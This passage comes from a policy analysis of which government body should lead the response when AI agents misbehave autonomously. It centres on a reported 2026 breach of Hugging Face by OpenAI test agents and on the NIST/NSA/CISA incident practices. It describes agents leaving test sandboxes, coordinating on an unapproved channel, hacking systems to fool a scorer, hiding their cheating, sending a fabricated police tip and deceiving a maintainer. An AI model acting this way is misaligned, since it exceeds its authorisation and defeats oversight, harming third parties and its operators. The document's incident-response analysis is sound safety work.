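# Which government body should lead the response when an AI agent misbehaves on its own

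## What counts as autonomous misbehaviour, and what a response has to do

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a course of action and carries it out through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that agents can plan and act autonomously, affect real-world systems, and be deployed with little or no human oversight, according to *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026). An agent may act on a wrong answer before anyone reviews it, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer.

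During 2026 several developers found that agents under test had done things nobody asked them to do. TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI models left a security exercise in July through a flaw in the surrounding infrastructure and reached Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 episodes of unauthorised action between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The executive's own count is over 80, and about half of the episodes reached an outside party. Mitiga, which sells security services, has some interest in a high count, but the developers' own disclosures are enough to show the problem.

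Many public bodies could claim the job of responding when an AI agent misbehaves on its own: AI testing institutes, cyber agencies, intelligence agencies, bank and transport regulators, and the newer regulators of AI developers. Which one should lead depends partly on what kind of event this is, and the US government had no settled name for it until October 2026.

### The control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. CISA is the civilian cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA lists the document of practices as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

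On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling executive agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term refers to whatever already counted as AI under federal law, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains, so here it does not mean a machine cleverer than any human. Several bodies changed their names to match. NIST's centre for testing frontier AI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC).

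The central term in the October document is the "SI control incident". According to the lawyer Frances M. Green's summary in the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits, either to define the task or to keep people overseeing it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it. The operator is whoever was running the agent, and the developer is whoever trained the model. They are often the same company.

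The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A plausible example is an operator discovering that a supposedly sealed test machine had an open route to the internet for a week, though the agent on it never used it.

The definition does not require harm, so it is broader than it first looks. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing and research body inside the British technology department, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. On the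 October wording this still looks like an incident rather than a near-miss, because the agent had already left the exercise and tried to deceive a stranger. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so this reading depends largely on the word "implicit", because testers do not expect to have to write down that real maintainers are off limits.

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads, such as a web page. It also excludes cases where someone has intentionally backdoored the model by planting a hidden behaviour in advance. In both cases the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed because a person directed it.

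There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Police and cyber agencies know how to find the person behind an attack, but when an agent departs from its task unprompted, investigators have to look instead at its training, environment and supervision. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations, and that the document mainly addresses companies training or testing agents, which none of the victims was doing when an agent hit it. Both points seem right. The cause matters for the investigation but hardly at all in the first hours. At that stage the victim sees only an intruder and nobody yet knows whether an attacker was steering it, so a response that waits for the classification will start late.

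Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are known. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI evaluation, run with the testing company Irregular, in which the model was told it had no internet access. It did have access, and the made-up name of its target happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real site. Its operators had instructed it to attack that name but not that site, and the definition alone does not settle whether the attack was "uninstructed". The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so an operator's mistake does not by itself exclude an event from the category.

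### How it differs from a cyber incident

The agencies compare their new term, "control incident", with "cybersecurity incident", which American law already defines at 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2). The National Law Review explains that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into someone else's network causes both kinds of incident.

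NIST staff had been working towards this split since the spring. At a workshop on 14 May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. In the first, the AI is the object, as when someone steals a model, poisons its training data or feeds it hostile inputs. Their working definition for this category, taken from an existing cyber playbook, covers any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. In the second, the AI is the subject, and its use or malfunction causes harm. Examples ranged from criminals using a model to help build a bioweapon to chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. The October category of control incident is narrower, since it excludes misuse and plain error, but it does not require harm.

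The two definitions sort some typical events as follows.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model | Yes | No |
| Hidden text on a web page leads an agent to leak its operator's files | Yes | No: the action counts as instructed |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with valid access to a company account makes a payment outside its task | Doubtful | Yes |

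The last row is doubtful because the agent has not broken into anything. Eurasia Review points out that an account can have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Some official definitions of a cyber incident would still include the payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counts violations of security or acceptable-use policies as cyber incidents "whether resulting from malicious activity or not", as quoted in Control Global's *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (2024).

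The agencies' own examples from outside the cyber domain include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outside parties and the unauthorised use of physical actuators, the motors and valves through which software moves things. At least one such case has occurred. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days. How such an event is classified affects what companies must report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that companies are legally required to report certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA, while the October practices only ask them to volunteer what is specific to control incidents.

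### The six response tasks

Whatever the category, somebody has to do six jobs, and the events of 2026 supply an example of each.

1. Receive reports. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, by TechRadar's account.
2. Find the cause. Irregular traced its customers' separate public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, SC Media reports.
3. Stop the agent. The October practices call for shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent obtained.
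4. Help victims. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three intrusions into real systems; two of the organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing until it told them.
5. Hold those responsible to account. Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and someone has to decide which company answers for that.
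6. Publish lessons. UK AISI reported its July tests, including what its own agents had done, on 4 August.

These jobs differ in urgency, since an agent needs stopping within minutes or hours, while a penalty can wait a year. They also interfere with each other. The October practices call for companies to preserve model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), logs and the actions that a control blocked, and to share timelines with the people affected. The National Law Review advises companies, where appropriate, to structure their investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction so that legal privilege protects them. That is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit, but it may prevent the public body trying to learn from an incident from reading the best account of it.

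Receiving reports is the easiest task to legislate for, but Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, warns against treating it as the whole job. The presentation describes reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after the event, and response as real-time containment and repair. It names regulators and oversight bodies as the key actors in reporting, and only internal teams and affected parties in response. Developers may well prefer this division. It works while the developer knows what its agent is doing and can stop it, but it offers little to a victim who has never heard of the developer, or to two countries that disagree about which of them should deal with the agent.

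### Leading, regulating and helping

A lead body is the public body answerable for the whole government response to an incident, even where others do parts of the work. It has to know whether someone is reading the logs and writing to the victims, though it need not do either itself. It also has to decide which task takes priority when two conflict, and answer to ministers or legislators if a task is not done.

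Regulating is a different job from responding to an incident. A regulator sets rules before anything goes wrong and enforces them afterwards, usually against companies in a defined field. It may have the power to fine a developer but have no one on duty when an agent escapes control at the weekend. One body can do both jobs, but a company that expects that body to penalise it has a reason to delay reporting an incident.

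Technical help is different again, and CAISSI is a clear example. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, describes a point of contact for industry that tests models, makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps to write standards, but it does not list incident response. A lead body would want access to such expertise, but technical expertise does not give an organisation authority over others.

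### Three tests for a lead body

The first test is whether the body has the technical capacity to read the agent's logs and judge the model, which takes staff, access, computing power and experience. Ordinary cybersecurity skills cover part of this. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that conventional monitoring may miss what goes on in an agent's reasoning, and that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce the event. Isolating one machine is not always enough, since an agent may have access to many connected services. The October practices also advise verifying key facts with humans and cross-checking them with models from outside the family under investigation, which requires access to a rival developer's models. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety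 institute, notes that responders who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend a whole system when a smaller step would have been enough.

The second is legal authority, meaning whom the body can compel and how quickly. It might be able to demand reports, evidence or access to a model, or to impose a penalty. The most drastic power is halt power, the legal authority to order a developer or hosting company to suspend a model or agent. Speed matters because agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants also warned of this. An order that takes three weeks to obtain can still help establish the cause, but it will come too late to stop an agent that is already copying itself. Jurisdiction also matters, because the developer, the hosting company and the victim may be in three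 different countries.

The third test is fit, meaning whether the body was set up to handle this kind of incident. An agency built to defend networks is clearly suited to respond to a break-in, but poorly suited to deal with a false police tip. A financial regulator might recognise an unauthorised payment at once, yet have no useful help for a software maintainer whom an agent is pestering. Fit therefore varies with the incident, while capacity and authority mostly do not.

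## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who responded, and with what powers

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity test and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two research groups have published accounts of the breach, so we can check who did each of the six response tasks.

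### The attack and the weeks around it

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

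According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets that other developers rely on.

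The dates below come from the technical report, Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
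| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A separate alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
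| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs jointly |

### What the wrong first picture cost

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had tricked, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In both cases the attacker would be human, which was a sensible assumption at the time. Clement Delangue, a co-founder, later said that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. But the assumption of a human attacker persisted elsewhere.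 ThaiCERT's notice of 21 July, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), still refers to unnamed "attackers".

OpenAI made the same mistake. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

The main harm was that the agents kept running. Hugging Face could remove them from its own servers but couldn't reach the machines the agents were working from. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster there. That activity set off the alert. At first nobody at OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face, so the company found the source of the breach partly by luck.

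Hugging Face also had to investigate without the best evidence. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, while Hugging Face had a log of about 17,000 events. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The filters would have caused this problem whoever the attacker was. However, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models once it knew the facts, and that help could have come several days earlier.

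The days lost before Hugging Face knew of OpenAI's involvement mattered mostly inside OpenAI. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing credentials, and it would have done the same had it known from the start. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

The two companies made the connection after OpenAI found the credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore already had a clue pointing to OpenAI. A public body with that evidence and a contact at each large developer might have asked OpenAI about it sooner, although it would have needed someone who could recognise the server's name.

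An even earlier chance came in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Another team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the server problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. Under the definition US agencies adopted in October, agents reaching the internet against the rules of their test would probably count as a control incident in itself. A duty to report it could have alerted a public body about six weeks before the breach, but only if the team that saw the behaviour had recognised it as reportable.

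### Who received reports

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the breach to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. It also reported the software flaws its agents had exploited to JFrog, which makes the affected product. OpenAI (2026) did not say that it had informed any public body, in its first announcement or in the updates it added on 28 and 29 July. Nor did it say so in the technical report's chapter on its initial response, where it credits outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, JFrog and Hugging Face.

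These statements do not give the date when CISA, the FBI or CAISSI learned of the breach, or describe what any of them did.

- CISA did not immediately reply when reporters asked about OpenAI's announcement, and neither did the NSA or the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). A slow press office is weak evidence about what an agency's analysts were doing.
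- The FBI is the obvious federal recipient of a report to law enforcement, but Hugging Face did not say that it was one.
- CAISSI, then still called CAISI, does not appear in OpenAI's announcement or in its account of the response.

The companies' accounts identify no official in charge, so another victim reading them would not learn whom to call. The agencies may still have been working on the case. Criminal investigators seldom announce their work, and a testing centre that depends on voluntary agreements with developers has reason to be discreet.

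The circle of victims later widened. On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and that some ran government websites. According to MeriTalk, newspapers identified the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among them. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the parent of the government's own testing centre was apparently one of those affected. (The separate breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the case that OpenAI took 84 days to report.)

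### Who found the cause

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its side with outside forensic specialists. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write a later technical post-mortem, concluded that the agent had been mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI investigated its own systems and had CrowdStrike check the findings.

The three-person research team from METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, working from about 1,300 transcripts. The team took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. The transcripts were so long that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A public body doing the same work would need comparable access and computing power, and people who know when to distrust the AI agents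 doing the reading.

OpenAI had said in July that the agents went to Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they went mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that cheating by probing the test environment had become more common during the research model's training, which had rewarded it.

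This matters for deciding which body should lead, because an ordinary cyber investigation would have found the stolen credentials and software flaws, which were worth fixing, but could easily have missed the impossible tasks and the training that rewarded cheating. OpenAI says it first treated the breach mainly as a security matter and only later understood it as a problem with how its models behave.

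The outside team worked on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI limited the study to 26 June to 13 July and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. It also excluded the agents' earlier conduct in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers say that OpenAI made no unexplained cuts that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when writing the report, they considered whether a harsh one might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Their findings are plainly not a whitewash, but OpenAI's terms left out why the early warnings failed and whether the repairs will work, both of which a lead body would want to know.

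Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued in remarks published by Common Dreams that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such a case. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined OpenAI's conduct had done so with the company's consent. They were calling for a new federal investigator, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the published accounts support their point about consent.

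### Who stopped the agents and helped the victims

OpenAI itself decided to stop the agents. It halted the active test runs soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and the next day it blocked the test from running. By 23 July it had reported that every task using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. The company owned the machines and needed nobody's permission, yet it took ten days from the 19 July alert to find everything it wanted to switch off. A government order to halt would have depended on the same search, so the power to issue one is worth less if the developer does not know where all the versions of its model are running.

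OpenAI has since set a faster standard for its staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system was tuned with hindsight, but the claim gives some idea of the speed a public body would have to match.

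The government's main new measure would probably not have helped. In early August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Its terms were still unclear in September, but a review triggered by release would miss a research model that its developer planned to keep in-house.

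The victims received most of their help from one another and from OpenAI. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity. OpenAI shared its findings with Hugging Face, contacted the other services whose customers' accounts its agents had used, and worked with JFrog to test the repairs. OpenAI does not mention any public body in its account of this work.

### Who held OpenAI to account and published the lessons

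Courts and prosecutors have powers that the researchers lacked, but they move slowly. On 29 September, 78 days after the attack ended, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group accuses the company of breaking the state's computer-access law. It wants an injunction, not damages, to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Common Dreams also mentions interest from several attorneys general. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry.

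The private parties were quicker to publish lessons. OpenAI presented its early findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and released the 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day the 91-page METR and Redwood report came out (page counts from Fortune, 2026). Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to release that much detail. The public knows a good deal about this breach because OpenAI chose to be open, and another developer might choose differently.

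### The test breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public may have waited more than three months to hear of the earliest intrusion, compared with eight days for OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach. This is partly because Hugging Face noticed its intruder and raised the alarm, whereas two of the organisations Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, records the official reaction as demands from Congress for testimony.

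Google and Meta account for some of the roughly 30 episodes TechRadar counted, but the count does not show whom each company's agents affected or whether any public body followed up. Comparing the developers fairly would require knowing, for every episode, at least when the agent acted and when the victim heard about it.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee responsible for disaster management held a hearing on the breach, entitled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (committee page, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. The invitation did not oblige Altman to attend, so the senators heard about the breach from the outsiders to whom OpenAI had given access.

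The most important of these was Chris Painter, METR's president. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He described agents that had found ways to cheat on their test and then spent days trying to hide it, and he called the attack on Hugging Face "an offshoot" of that larger effort. Liu reports that Painter put the number of agents launched at about 10,000, lower than the "tens of thousands" in METR's own report. The testimony and the report agree on the figures for the message board and the attack.

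Painter also warned that agents now do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked the government and developers to publish more about incidents, safeguards and their models' abilities, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, shared the concern and said many incidents may never become public.

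Hawley focused more on liability, arguing that AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might already cover some cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof of what a person intended. Ohm suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside that rule, since it injured nobody and a platform for developers is not obviously critical infrastructure.

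Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, came closest to addressing who should lead. He asked Congress to give the companies that run essential services a clearer federal point of contact during an attack. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords. That was not a control incident, because a person was behind the attack, but a utility would need the same federal contact in a control incident.

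Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, predicted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that companies which automate their own research will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Three investigators with six days on site could not cope with a swarm that size, and probably no existing agency could.

The senators disagreed about whether tighter rules would give China an advantage, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Several bills were already before Congress, including one that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

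## The US testing centre, CAISSI

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST, helped write the first federal guidance on control incidents, which invites developers to report such incidents to the centre. This makes it an obvious candidate to lead the response. However, it is small, cannot compel anyone to do anything, and relies on developers to give it access to their models.

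### Staff, money and access

NIST gives no staff number on the centre's page. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the centre as "tiny", with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If CAISSI had paid for the model access that METR and Redwood Research used to study the Hugging Face agents, it would have spent 4% of its annual budget on only part of that investigation.

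The centre lost two directors in 2026. Citing the Washington Post, MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Collin Burns had to leave in April after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director then took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

It also struggles to hire. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. A NIST job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, cites a "severe shortage of candidates". Staff may not stay long either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the centre, lists four of its eight authors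 as former NIST employees.

CAISSI has better access to models than its budget would suggest. It began working with OpenAI and Anthropic early in the Trump administration, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. By June 2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these as covering tests before and after release. But the agreements are voluntary and may not cover every important model, such as the in-house research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

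NIST says CAISSI's official remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. The centre does not lead classified testing. If an agent got into a classified network, CAISSI could advise on the model, but another agency would have to run the investigation.

### Why testers are good at finding causes

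Someone who has tested a model before knows how it normally behaves. If the model often tried to fool the scorer in earlier tests, a break-in may be another example of that behaviour. If it never did, investigators have reason to look for something new, such as a changed instruction, a fault in the test environment or a hidden attacker.

Testers can also rerun the task with one thing changed. In the Hugging Face case, they could have swapped the impossible tasks for solvable ones and checked whether the agents still looked for the scorer. They would have had to repeat this many times, because a model can act differently under identical conditions.

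CAISSI's research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to what Wijk and colleagues found behind the breach. Since CAISSI tests models from several rival developers, it could probably also do the cross-checking with outside models that the October practices recommend. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse its logs, so its officials could tell a victim how far to trust such a model.

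The centre's own staff have described the limits of test experience. Rao and colleagues point out that developers and evaluators mostly test models in controlled environments that cannot reproduce real use, and that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that a model was not at fault. A rerun may also mislead if the model recognises it as a test.

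CAISSI looks much weaker in an emergency. The duties listed in the job notice are designing evaluations, running experiments, tracking AI progress and briefing officials. Neither the notice nor the centre's official remit mentions round-the-clock cover, teams that can go to a company's site, or help for victims. Attacks can start outside working hours, as the Hugging Face attack did on a Saturday. With more money, CAISSI could set up a weekend rota fairly soon, but dealing with victims takes procedures and practice that a research centre has had little reason to develop.

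### No statute, and two bills

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. The executive branch created it, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in 2025 without needing a new law. It has no legal power to demand a report, evidence or access to a model, or to order a halt.

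The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year in funding for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. They published it as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it, and did not say when or whether they would do so.

Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, which got further. It would make the centre permanent with a budget of $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. In late July, just after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, he was still arguing for more money. In November, the Associated Press still reported the budget as $10 million.

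A budget of $100 million would give CAISSI slightly more money than its British counterpart, which gets about $80 million according to the Associated Press, but it would not give the centre authority over developers. Under the draft, CAISSI would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate systems and monitor progress, much as it does now. A separate provision would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, which would help more with control incidents than the extra money would.

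### The ten practices

CAISSI's main contribution to incident response so far is the October document it wrote with the NSA and CISA. The document draws partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to CISA, the document is particularly meant for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The OpenAI test that went wrong in July closely matches that description.

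The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages. The table is based on accounts in the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | Some of the recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place | Give agents only the access they need; allow network traffic only to approved addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Get people ready to respond | Run drills, use outside auditors, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
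| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model's reasoning as well as the network; plant "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Store tamper-resistant logs; check whether similar agents took part |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down affected runs automatically; remove any back doors the agent left |
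| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Make the reports the law requires, then volunteer the rest |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

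Under Practice 7, when an incident happens during training, the developer should repair the model without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. Punishing a model for getting caught, for example, may teach it to hide better. This is good advice that a general cyber agency might well have missed, and it shows why a lead body would want CAISSI's help.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. A company that ignored them might therefore find it harder to defend itself in a later lawsuit.

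### Two routes for reports

Under Practice 9, companies make their legally required reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. They can then volunteer information about the AI side of an incident to CAISSI and to SISC, the NSA's AI security centre. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

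If the practices had existed in July, Hugging Face might have told CISA and the police about stolen credentials and software flaws. OpenAI might have told CAISSI and SISC about impossible tasks and a model that had learned to cheat, but only if it chose to. Neither set of reports alone would have been enough to explain the breach. The warning signs in May would probably have gone only to CAISSI and SISC, if anywhere, because no outside company had yet reported a break-in.

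There are reasons to keep the routes apart. CISA does not need a transcript of a model's reasoning to warn other companies about a software flaw, and engineers may speak more freely to testers than to the police. However, someone has to combine the information from the separate reports, and the practices do not assign that job to any agency or name a lead body. A developer could report to all four recipients exactly as the document describes, and still no official would be responsible for telling a victim whose agent had attacked it.

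NIST keeps the same division in its later plans. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its general incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants at NIST's May workshop had asked for clear responsibilities. NIST set no deadlines for the work.

### What the practices leave to the victims

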